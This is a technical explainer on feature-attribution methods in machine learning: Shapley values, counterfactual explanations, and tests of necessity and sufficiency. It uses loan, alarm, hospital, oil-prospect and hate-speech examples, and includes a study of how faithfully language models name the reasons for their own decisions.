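Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, explaining classifiers for youth, attractiveness and gender. On average across 100 images, the classifiers linked makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows to being young, attractive and female. These results are plausible, but the researchers judged them by looking at the images and had no true scores for comparison.

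The score measures how much an attribute changed, without testing whether the change was needed. If the generator tends to add lipstick whenever it adds makeup, lipstick gets a high score even if the classifier ignores it. The frequency score has the same weakness, and nothing in this method enforces sparsity. Undoing one attribute at a time and running the classifier again would test whether each change was needed. For future work, Goldwasser and Hooker suggest the related step of restricting the search to changes that the labelled attributes can describe.

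That step would also help with a limit they demonstrate. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the main visible change is shorter hair, cut off below the ears. Hair length is not among the 40 labels, so no score reflects it, and in other images "wavy hair" seems to stand in for it. A list of scores can therefore look complete when it leaves out the change that mattered most.

### Keeping a set or removing it

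Mothilal and colleagues claim that SHAP focuses on sufficiency and counterfactual explanations on necessity, reasoning that a Shapley value averages, over all configurations of the other features, how often including a feature leads to the observed outcome. If SHAP measured only sufficiency and counterfactual explanations only necessity, the theorem's equality would be surprising, because a sufficiency score would have to equal a necessity score for every maximally sparse counterfactual.

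The part about SHAP is only half of the picture. The refusal rate v(S), with only the facts in S kept, measures sufficiency. One can instead remove S from the full set of facts F and measure how much the refusal rate falls:

$$v^*(S)=v(F)-v(F\setminus S)$$

This measures necessity, and game theorists call v* the dual of v. The Shapley values of a game and its dual are equal, a property known as self-duality. To see why, take an order in which feature i joins after the features in T, and let U be the features that come after i. In the reversed order, i joins after the features in U. Its gain in the dual game is then

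$$v^*(U\cup\{i\})-v^*(U)=\bigl[v(F)-v(T)\bigr]-\bigl[v(F)-v(T\cup\{i\})\bigr]=v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)$$

This equals its gain in the original game. Each order has exactly one reverse, so the averages agree. A Shapley value is therefore an average gain in sufficiency, as Watson and colleagues proved, and it is equally an average gain in necessity.

The property is well known outside this debate. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) compares the two games to two ways of choosing variables for a statistical model, starting with none and adding them or starting with all and dropping them. It also notes that two measures of how much of an output's variance a group of inputs explains lead to the same Shapley values, because one is the dual of the other. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) uses the equality to reward parties who pool their data.

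The refused applicant's scores, with coin tosses as the reference, show how the two properties mix:

| | Low income | Missed payment | Small savings | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in refusal rate when added to nothing | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Fall in refusal rate when removed from everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.432 | 0.141 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The first row measures sufficiency alone and equals Mothilal and colleagues' beta minus the base rate. The second row measures necessity for this applicant. The Shapley value gives each of these rows a weight of one quarter and spreads the remaining half over the sets in between. The missed payment's Shapley value is lower than its first-row value because its second-row value is zero.

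Self-duality also explains why the Shapley value could not distinguish the bank that refuses applicants for either a missed payment or heavy debts from the bank that refuses only for both. The two rules are duals of each other, so they must get the same scores. For additive models, the difference between keeping and removing a feature doesn't matter, because the feature's effect is the same whichever other features are present.

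The part of the claim about counterfactuals is true of a counterfactual explanation but not of the scores calculated from it. The facts that a counterfactual changes are necessary as a group, because changing them together alters the decision. But when a maximally sparse counterfactual changes more than one fact, none of them is a but-for cause. For example, in the counterfactual with a clean record and larger savings, restoring either the missed payment or the small savings is enough to bring back the refusal. The missed payment gets its normalised score of 1/3 entirely from counterfactuals like this one, in which it was enough for a refusal by itself but not necessary.

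Other ways of dividing credit do distinguish keeping from removing. The Deegan–Packel index takes all the minimal sets that produce an outcome, gives each the same credit, and divides it equally among the set's members. Applied to the loan applicant, it gives different scores for the two families of sets:

| | Low income | Missed payment | Small savings | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan–Packel, minimal sufficient sets | 5/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |
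| Deegan–Packel, minimal flip sets | 4/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| Shapley value, either way | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The middle row is the normalised frequency over all the minimal flips. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers indices of this kind for minimal sufficient sets. It rules out the Shapley value because the Shapley formula and some of the Shapley axioms refer to sets that are not minimal. The full list of minimal sufficient sets is still enough to calculate the Shapley values in the last row, since a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one of them. The disagreement is about whether larger sets, which contain facts the decision didn't need, should influence the scores. If they do, low income gains the most, because it is in every sufficient set.

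## Testing whether top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient

When features interact, a list of attributions doesn't show which changes would flip the decision, but anyone who can run the model can try those changes directly. In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues used this idea to test whether a decision depended on the features that LIME or SHAP ranks highest. They used a counterfactual generator, a tool that searches for altered inputs that get a different decision.

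### The procedure

One chooses a rank k to test and a number n of counterfactuals to request for each case. Then, for each of N cases:

1. Rank the features by the size of their LIME or SHAP scores, and take the one in place k.
2. Let the generator change only that feature. Count the counterfactuals that flip the decision and differ from one another.
3. Let the generator change everything except that feature, and count again.
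4. Let the generator change all the features, and count a third time.

With V for the total counts over all the cases, the scores are

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{V_{\text{only}}}{nN},\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{V_{\text{all}}-V_{\text{except}}}{nN}$$

Necessity is high if changing the feature alone usually flips the decision. Sufficiency is high if the decision becomes much harder to flip when the feature is held fixed. The sufficiency formula compares the number of counterfactuals found with and without that restriction, because a generator sometimes fails even when it can change every feature, and those failures would otherwise look like evidence of sufficiency.

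Mothilal and colleagues use these scores to approximate alpha and beta, their degrees of necessity and sufficiency. The refused loan applicant shows how close the approximation is. Suppose the generator never misses a counterfactual:

| Counterfactuals requested (n) | Necessity of low income | Sufficiency of low income | Sufficiency of missed payment | Sufficiency of small savings, or of no guarantor |
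|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The necessity of low income falls as n rises. A yes-or-no fact has only one other value, so changing it gives one counterfactual however many are requested. The other three facts have a necessity of 0 at every n. Sufficiency rises with n. When n is 1, every fact has a sufficiency of 0, because some change to the other facts gets her the loan, and one such change is enough to bring the score to 0. When n is 8, the sufficiency scores equal beta, because the other three facts have eight combinations. With 20 features, eight counterfactuals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so in practice the test measures whether exceptions exist, not how common they are.

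### Results on income and credit data

Mothilal and colleagues ran the test on 200 random test cases from each of three datasets, Adult, Lending Club and German credit. They requested one to eight counterfactuals per case from two generators, DiCE and their own implementation of Wachter's search. DiCE was the only popular library that explicitly let users choose which features could change. As a benchmark, they also let the generators change all the features outside the top three at once.

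| | German credit | Adult | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Necessity of each top-three feature | Never above 50%, often below 30% | Low, but less strikingly so | Almost 100% for LIME's top feature when n is 1, then falls quickly |
| Necessity of all the other features together | Almost 100% | Higher than any top-three feature | Higher than the top feature with DiCE when n is above 4 |
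| Sufficiency of each top-three feature | Near 0 | Near 0 | Below 20% with DiCE, even for the top feature |

Lending Club differs because one feature dominates it, the grade the company gives every loan. The grade has seven levels and is based on several factors, including the credit score. LIME ranked it first in 98% of the test cases and SHAP in 73%. The grade's necessity falls partly because each grade has only six alternatives. If one requests eight different counterfactuals, its necessity can't exceed 75%, even if every other grade would flip the decision.

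Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, so the rankings were mostly in the right order. The exception was LIME's second feature on Adult, usually the person's education. Letting the top three features change together raised their necessity, but not to 100% when n was above 1. Keeping all three fixed left sufficiency as low as before.

The same study compared LIME and SHAP scores with frequency scores, the share of counterfactuals that change a feature. On German credit, the correlation between DiCE's frequencies and either LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 at every n, and sometimes negative. In 98% of cases, the two features that DiCE changed most were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. These two features are unlikely to matter most for nearly every applicant, so the frequencies may reflect how DiCE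 generates counterfactuals more than how the model decides. Frequencies from Wachter's search correlated better with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's frequencies.

LIME and SHAP agreed closely on Adult and Lending Club when the researchers averaged the scores over all cases, but their rankings for single cases differed significantly for most features. On Adult, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP ranked race, occupation and type of employer higher. Someone checking the model for bias could reach different conclusions depending on which method they used.

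### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues suspected that datasets with few features make explanation methods look more consistent than they are. They therefore repeated the study on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. They trained it on about 252,000 records, and it reached a precision and a recall of 0.81. LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation here, and each method favoured a different group of features:

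| Group of features | Number | Method that ranks the group highest |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements at triage, such as severity | 13 | DiCE frequencies |
| Demographic details, such as race and insurance | 9 | SHAP |
| Complaints the patient reports, each yes or no | 200 | LIME |

SHAP and the counterfactuals suggest that demographic details can change a prediction, but a hospital that looked only at LIME might conclude that the model hardly uses them. The researchers note that these details may be medically relevant, so their influence does not prove that the model is unfair.

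SHAP gave most complaints a score near zero. Because SHAP runs slowly with a large reference dataset, the researchers used a single reference case containing each feature's median value. Few patients report any particular complaint, so the median is presumably "no", and SHAP gives a score of exactly 0 to any feature whose value matches the reference. LIME's random alterations don't have this effect. The choice of reference case could explain much of the disagreement, and the researchers say it may have limited SHAP's performance.

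In the necessity test, SHAP's higher-ranked features again flipped more decisions. With LIME, the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as the first or the second. In about 26% of cases that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a grade the triage nurse assigns, so LIME had ranked a very influential feature below two weaker ones. No top-three feature had any measurable sufficiency with either method.

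### Why the test is harsher than it looks

On German credit, the benchmark's generator could change either one top-ranked feature or any of the 131,071 combinations of the 17 features outside the top three. A success rate near 100% for such a large group is very weak evidence about any one feature in it. The loan applicant's case has the same imbalance. Her missed payment, second in the SHAP ranking, has a necessity of 0, while the other three facts together have a necessity of 1. Comparing groups of equal size would be fairer. Changing the top two facts, low income and the missed payment, gets her the loan, while changing the savings and the guarantor doesn't. Counting each case once, as flipped or not, would also avoid penalizing features that yield few counterfactuals because they have few possible values.

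A generator that misses counterfactuals distorts both scores. Misses lower measured necessity when only one feature may change, and they raise measured sufficiency when the top feature must stay fixed. On Lending Club, Wachter's search often couldn't find several different counterfactuals without changing the top feature, so that feature looked more sufficient than it did with DiCE. Subtracting the count found with the feature fixed from the unrestricted count corrects only for failures that also occur when every feature is free. It also means that a feature's sufficiency can't exceed the share of requested counterfactuals found with every feature free. On the hospital data, DiCE's share fell from 99% when one counterfactual was requested per patient to 68% when eight were requested, so no feature could have scored above 0.68 with eight. Only 53 of the 200 patients got all eight.

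One fix is to report these success rates and exclude cases where the unrestricted search fails. For models that are small enough, a better fix is to replace the generator with a logic solver like those that find minimal sufficient sets. Unlike a failed search, a solver can prove that no counterfactual exists.

Sufficiency would almost inevitably have been near zero whichever feature LIME and SHAP ranked first. Holding one feature fixed guarantees a decision only if that feature belongs to every minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the decision, and even small tree models gave people in the German credit data dozens of these sets on average. A better test would hold the top feature fixed, then the top two, and so on, and report how many it takes before the decision can no longer flip. For the loan applicant, it takes two. Mothilal and colleagues tried holding the top three fixed,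 but that leaves 17 features free in the German credit data. Another option is to hold the top features fixed, draw the others at random, and report how often the decision stays the same, which measures beta directly.

A high-ranking feature can fail both the necessity and sufficiency tests and still have the correct Shapley value. The necessity test measures only the feature's effect when all the other features are in place, and the sufficiency test, in its beta form, measures only its effect when none of them are. The Shapley formula gives each of these two cases a weight of 1/d for d features, so together they make up 10% of the average for 20 features and less than 1% for 222. The test results do show that a reader who takes "important" to mean "changing this would help" will often be wrong.

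The ranking and the test can also use different replacement values. In the 2021 study, SHAP compared each case with the median one, while the generators could move a feature to any value that worked. Such choices affect rankings. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that drawing replacement values from similar cases instead of from the whole dataset left between 50% and 93% of the top three features in place, depending on the data. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, found that the choice of nearby cases affects how well a ranking matches measured necessity and sufficiency. A fair test would use the same replacement values as the ranking.

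### Oil and gas prospects without a generator

*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for its test but without the generator. Its data cover more than 200 drilled prospects and come from a consortium that scores seismic signs of oil and gas. Four models predicted whether drilling would succeed: a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest, and a weighted vote of the three. Each was right about 73% to 75% of the time on held-out data.

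The necessity test varies one feature of a prospect, keeps the rest fixed, and records how often the prediction flips. The sufficiency test picks a reference prospect, takes the test cases with the opposite prediction, and gives them the reference's value for the feature being tested. The sufficiency score is the share of those cases that switch to the reference's prediction. This score is close to Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which also starts from cases without the outcome. The method avoids the generator's failures and measures how common exceptions are, but it still changes one feature at a time and assumes that features are independent.

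They hypothesised that a robust ranking should fall steadily in both necessity and sufficiency from the first place down. For 101 test prospects, the results were mixed:

| Test | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Second place beats first for naive Bayes and the vote | Second place beats first for naive Bayes and the vote |
| Model with the most robust necessity order | Random forest | Logistic regression and random forest |
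| Sufficiency | No clear verdict given | Order holds well for all four models |

The two failures are hardly independent, because the vote gives naive Bayes five times the weight of each of the other two models. One feature also dominates, as the loan grade did on Lending Club. With all features included, SHAP ranked a calibrated estimate of the chance of success first for 55 to 76 of the 101 prospects, depending on the model.

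Chowdhury and colleagues compute each feature's average necessity and sufficiency over the whole dataset, then score each rank by averaging these values over the features that hold it. An explanation can therefore score well by including features that usually matter, even if they don't matter for the prospect in question. That may be acceptable for their purpose, which is choosing a model and an explanation tool, but a geologist can't use the scores to check whether a particular explanation is right.

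### Words in hate speech classifiers

A word has no opposite value to switch to, so Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use a language model to write replacements. To score a word's necessity, they hide random sets of words that include it, let the language model fill the gaps, and measure how often the classifier's label changes. To score its sufficiency, they keep the word, hide others, and measure how often the label stays the same. The necessity score gives more weight to replacements that change fewer words.

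They trained the gap-filling language model only on harmless text. Otherwise, the model might add abuse next to a group's name, making the name look sufficient for a "hateful" label that the added words had caused. In "I hate women", a good classifier should treat "women" as necessary for that label, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not as sufficient.

Balkır and colleagues scored the names of two groups, women and Muslims, in openly hateful test sentences. They did this for six classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate or abuse in general. Then they checked the scores against behaviour on different sentences, which makes this a stronger test than any that judges explanations by the quantity they were built to measure. Here are the results for Muslims:

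| Classifier's training data | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Neutral or positive sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta 2018, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta 2018, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson 2017, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson 2017, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen 2021, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
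| Vidgen 2021, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

The two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data have nearly the same SHAP score, but one flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flags 22%. Their sufficiency scores differ clearly. LIME gives a score of almost zero to a word that caused the 78% rate.

However, the advantage over SHAP comes largely from that one pair. For women, the three classifiers that flagged the most harmless sentences (31% to 42%, compared with 2% for the others) had the three highest scores on both sufficiency and SHAP.

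A classifier that reacts to abusive language regardless of its target should have low necessity scores. The classifiers with the lowest and highest scores fit this expectation. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity for the two groups and flagged 72% of insults to individuals and 37% of insults to objects, while the Vidgen hate classifier had the highest and flagged neither kind of insult. The pattern is weaker between these extremes, where the Vidgen abuse classifier had a necessity of 0.82 for both groups but still flagged 61% of insults to individuals. Flagging those insults is not an error for a model trained to detect abuse, so the scores here describe what a classifier responds to more than how well it works.

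### Language models that name their own reasons

The 2021 findings hold only in part for newer models, and the evidence comes from a different kind of explanation, the model's own account of its decision. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to make a decision and name the three factors that influenced it most. In one task, a model recommended one of 13 financial advisors to a client described by 18 facts. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four risky passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Each task had 100 synthetic cases.

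A factor's necessity is the share of three trials in which changing it changes the answer, and its sufficiency is the share in which the answer stays the same when the other changeable information is hidden. The table gives averages over the eight configurations. An unnamed factor counts as "left out" if it scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three factors the model named.

| | Advisor recommendation | Prompt risk |
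|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left out, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left out, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

As in 2021, higher-ranked factors tended to score higher, but the top three often left out a factor that scored higher than one of them. The omission rates are not as bad as they look, because if scores never tied, three factors picked at random from 18 would leave out a higher-scoring one 99.9% of the time.

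Pawar and colleagues also compared groups of equal size, which the 2021 study did not do. For the advisor task, the three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring unnamed facts had 0.561. The named facts scored slightly higher even though the comparison favored the unnamed ones, which the researchers picked by their measured scores. With three trials per fact, some high scores are luck. The researchers scored each fact separately and did not change the three together.

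The near-zero sufficiency scores from 2021 did not recur in the advisor task, where the strongest unnamed fact had an average sufficiency of 0.492, higher than any of the three named facts. This fits the explanation that the earlier scores were near zero because the test searched for a single exception. But some models may also choose the same advisor whenever most of a profile is missing, which could raise the scores. Comparing these scores with those for an entirely hidden profile would show whether this happens.

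Measured necessity also depends on the size of the change. In the prompt task, the first-named passage had an average necessity of 0.706 when it was replaced with a passage from a contrasting risk category, but only 0.311 when it was replaced with another passage of the same kind. In the second case, it scored about the same as the other two passages.

Models sometimes cited the risks that sound most alarming. They cited attempts to bypass a model's safety rules most often, but requests for harmful content had the greatest measured effect on the ratings by both criteria. Anyone who used the citations to decide which passages to monitor would choose the wrong ones.

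More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors, but it helped less with ordering them. As reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of answers that left out a more sufficient fact fell from 76% to 40% in the advisor task and from 25% to 3% in the prompt task. In the advisor task, the correlation between the stated order and necessity rose from 0.194 with no reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then dropped to 0.353 at high effort.

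## Finding why two explanations of one decision disagree, and what to report

If the bank explains the applicant's refusal in three ways, it gets three different answers:

| Explanation | Low income | Missed payment | Small savings | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (1 if it changes the fact) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency over the three minimal flips | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
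| SHAP, coin tosses as the reference | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The nearest counterfactual gives the shortest way to get the loan, the frequency is the fraction of the three ways that includes a given fact, and SHAP averages a fact's effect over all combinations of the others.

Disagreements are harder to trace in practice because nobody can read the model's decision rule. Six checks cover the usual causes. Their order matters because a mismatch in the output or the reference can produce the same signs as any of the later causes.

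| Check | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do both explanations concern the yes-or-no decision, or does one concern the score behind it? | A high-scoring feature belongs to no minimal flip set | Run the attribution on the decision, or report the scores with the margin |
| 2. Do they share a reference distribution? | The ranking changes with the replacement values | Recompute both with one reference |
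| 3. How many minimal flips exist, and which did the tool show? | Two counterfactuals name different features and both work | List every flip, or say how many exist |
| 4. Do features interact, or does the decision have several sufficient grounds? | Adding a feature to nothing has a different effect from removing it from everything | Report sets of features |
| 5. Did someone bar features from changing, or make them costly? | A high-scoring feature enters the counterfactuals only when the restriction goes | Apply the same restriction to both |
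| 6. Do reruns with new random seeds differ? | One method with identical settings gives a new order | Draw more samples or calculate exactly |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, proposes a similar protocol. The first steps are to confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then to compare how they fill in missing features. Methods that differ on these points compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Only the sixth check can reveal an unstable method.

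### The score or the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a three-feature example of the first mismatch. A system acts when its score is at least 1, and the score is

$$\hat Y=A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

In the case being explained, all three yes-or-no features are present, so the score is 22. With "absent" as the replacement value, SHAP gives A₃ 10 points and the other two 6 each. But A₃ cannot affect the decision, because it adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough to reach the threshold of 1. Running SHAP on the decision instead gives A₁ and A₂ 1/2 each and A₃ 0.

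If a bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%, a fact that raises an applicant's risk from 40% to 60% will have a high attribution score but may make no difference to the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame the attribution methods for this, since they weren't designed to explain decisions.

### The reference

They also ran a case study on Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression on twelve features and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 23%. To explain four refusals, they first replaced features with their averages over the data. Then they replaced each feature with the value that a regression predicts for approved applicants who are similar in other respects. Here is what happened to one applicant, who had asked for $28,000:

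| Reference | Loan amount | Annual income | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | $16,122 above | $9,065 below | Six, including the loan amount alone |
| Similar approved applicants | $123 above | $32,568 below | One: income |

The applicant asked for too much compared with everyone, but asked for a normal amount and earned far too little compared with similar people who got credit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that averages may suit an investor deciding whether to fund the loan, while the applicant may need the comparison with similar people.

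American credit law leaves the same choice open. Lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the official commentary suggests two ways to find them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for payment history. People who barely passed average 20 and 18, and all applicants average 22 and 30. Her main reason is income under the first method and payment history under the second.

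Changing the replacement values can also make a single method give conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies methods that block out part of an image and record the change in a model's output. For models that detect floods in satellite radar images, the resulting scores vary with the blocking settings.

### The flips that exist and the flips on show

SHAP ranked the same features highest for loans 1 and 4, two of the four Lending Club refusals in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' paper. With averages as the reference, loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and loan 4 had fifteen, but the only one they shared was a smaller loan. An average income alone would also have got loan 4 approved, whereas for loan 1 it would have had to be combined with another change.

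Two tools could therefore each return one counterfactual for loan 4, name entirely different features, and both be right. They would disagree because each shows only one of the fifteen counterfactuals. To know how many there are, the bank has to search exhaustively. The search in this study starts with the changes that lower the score most and, by default, stops after 30 combinations, so it can miss some. With twelve features and one replacement value for each, there are only 4,095 combinations, so the bank could try them all.

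### Interactions and several sufficient grounds

In another test on loan 4, the researchers let only the loan amount and the income change, and ran SHAP. SHAP gave each feature 1/2, and changing either one was enough for an approval. Then they made the lender stricter by lowering the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 1/2, so the scores alone did not distinguish the two refusals.

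This is the same problem as with the two banks, where one refuses people for either of two faults and the other only for both, but in real data. Because this model is a logistic regression, SHAP scores in log-odds, together with the distance to the cut-off, would have shown exactly which resets change the decision at either cut-off. The researchers lost that information by running SHAP on the decision instead. A bank with an additive model should report the scores and the margin, while a bank whose model has interactions needs to list the sets of features whose reset changes the decision.

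When features interact, a but-for cause can even score 0. In another three-feature example from the same paper, A₃ turns the decision on if both other features are present and turns it off if exactly one is. These effects cancel out over the six possible orders of adding the features, so SHAP gives A₃ a score of 0. All three features are present in this case, so removing A₃ alone reverses the decision.

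### When SHAP scores a fact that the decision did not need

Some logicians think the scores themselves are at fault. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and therefore to no minimal flip set. Their main example is a decision tree that works like a burglar alarm. The alarm sounds if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors has tripped. The alarm is currently armed and silent, and no sensor has tripped.

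The three quiet sensors form the only minimal sufficient set for the silence, and tripping any one of them would set off the alarm. Arming is irrelevant because the alarm would also be silent if it were not armed. When the reference sets each feature by a coin toss, SHAP gives arming a score of 0.172 and each sensor −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

The signs partly explain this. Arming raises the average chance of a sound from 3/16 to 3/8, so its score is positive, and someone who asks why the alarm is silent should look at the negative scores. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because, they argue, arming plays no role in keeping the alarm silent or in making it sound. The second claim seems too strong, because tripping a sensor would do nothing if the alarm were not armed. The two sides also define "no influence" differently. In SHAP,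 a feature has no influence if changing it never affects the output, whatever the values of the other features, while for the logicians it has none if no minimal set for this case includes it.

They also checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no features, sixteen cases each. Their headline figures give the share of rules with at least one problem case. Dividing the number of problems by the number of cases gives an upper limit on how many cases have one:

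| Problem with the Shapley values | Share of rules | Share of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

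The serious problems are therefore much rarer than the first column suggests. The count also weights every rule equally, including erratic ones no lender would use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in rules with any number of features, but does not establish how common this is.

The original bank's rule shows a mild form of the problem. Take an applicant like the first one but with a guarantor. The bank refuses her because of her low income and missed payment, and her savings and guarantor are irrelevant. With coin tosses, SHAP gives 0.401 to income, 0.318 to the missed payment, 0.026 to small savings and −0.057 to the guarantor. The relevant facts get much higher scores, but the other two scores are not 0. With an ideal applicant as the reference, the scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0.

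### Proposed repairs

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep the Shapley formula but give a set of kept features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The three alarm sensors get 1/3 each. The first loan applicant's scores become 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as SHAP's with an ideal applicant as the reference. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the old way of assigning values to sets is the only source of the flaws. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also bases importance scores on logical explanations.

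Létoffé and colleagues motivate the change with an example. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. When both features are 1, x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1. Yet if the features are independent fair coin tosses, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. The score for x₁ is 0 because knowing x₁ raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x₂ is known, and these two effects cancel.

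This example fails the first of the six checks. The logical test checks whether the output is exactly 1, while SHAP explains how large the output is. Running SHAP on whether the output is 1 gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0, which removes the disagreement without a new formula. The alarm is a harder case for SHAP because the alarm's output is already yes or no.

The new scores have two drawbacks. They ignore degrees of sufficiency, so a set of features that leads to a refusal 99% of the time counts as 0, the same as a set that has no effect. Also, for complex models, nuSHAP, the tool that estimates these scores, checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, which may be the training data. If nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact bank balance, no case can show that her balance is insufficient, so nuSHAP treats it as sufficient for the refusal by itself.

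Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. Their measure of overlap is 1 when the top five features match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0 for the digits and ranged from about 0.05 to 0.84 for the tabular datasets. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is true of some datasets but not of those with averages of 0.7 and 0.84. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because it only measures how far two definitions of importance diverge.

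### Barred features and random seeds

A counterfactual tool usually lets its user rule out some changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his high risk of a heart attack. The shortest explanation might be that he is male, which doesn't help him, so they assign an infinite cost to changing sex, and the search looks at his daily habits instead. An attribution computed without that restriction may still rank sex first.

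The remedy is to restrict the attribution too. In SHAP, one can do this by setting the reference value of the feature that can't change to the person's own value. Suppose the loan applicant can't raise her income this year. With her own low income as the reference for income and ideal values as the references for everything else, SHAP gives 2/3 to the missed payment and 1/6 each to savings and guarantor. The two remaining minimal flips both include a clean record, so the missed payment also has the highest frequency. The disagreement at the start of this section arose partly because the two explanations made different assumptions about whether income could change.

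Random sampling can make explanations disagree without any such reason. Savings and guarantor have equal Shapley values for the first applicant. If a tool estimates these values from 24 randomly drawn orders, with an ideal applicant as the reference, the two estimates differ in about 80% of runs. Savings may rank higher in one run and guarantor in the next. Drawing more orders narrows the gap but rarely closes it, so the bank should report the spread over several runs and treat features whose difference falls within that spread as tied.

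### How often explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) made this disagreement a research topic with *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had met the problem in their daily work. They also measured disagreement among six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that people use interchangeably. These figures show that the problem is common, but they don't separate its causes, and methods with different outputs and references were bound to differ.

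One response is to make the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the explainers disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. It attributes disagreement between comparable methods to how they replace missing features and how they treat interactions, which correspond to the second and fourth checks. Explanations that agree can still be wrong, and a ranking that two methods agree on may not show the applicant what to change.

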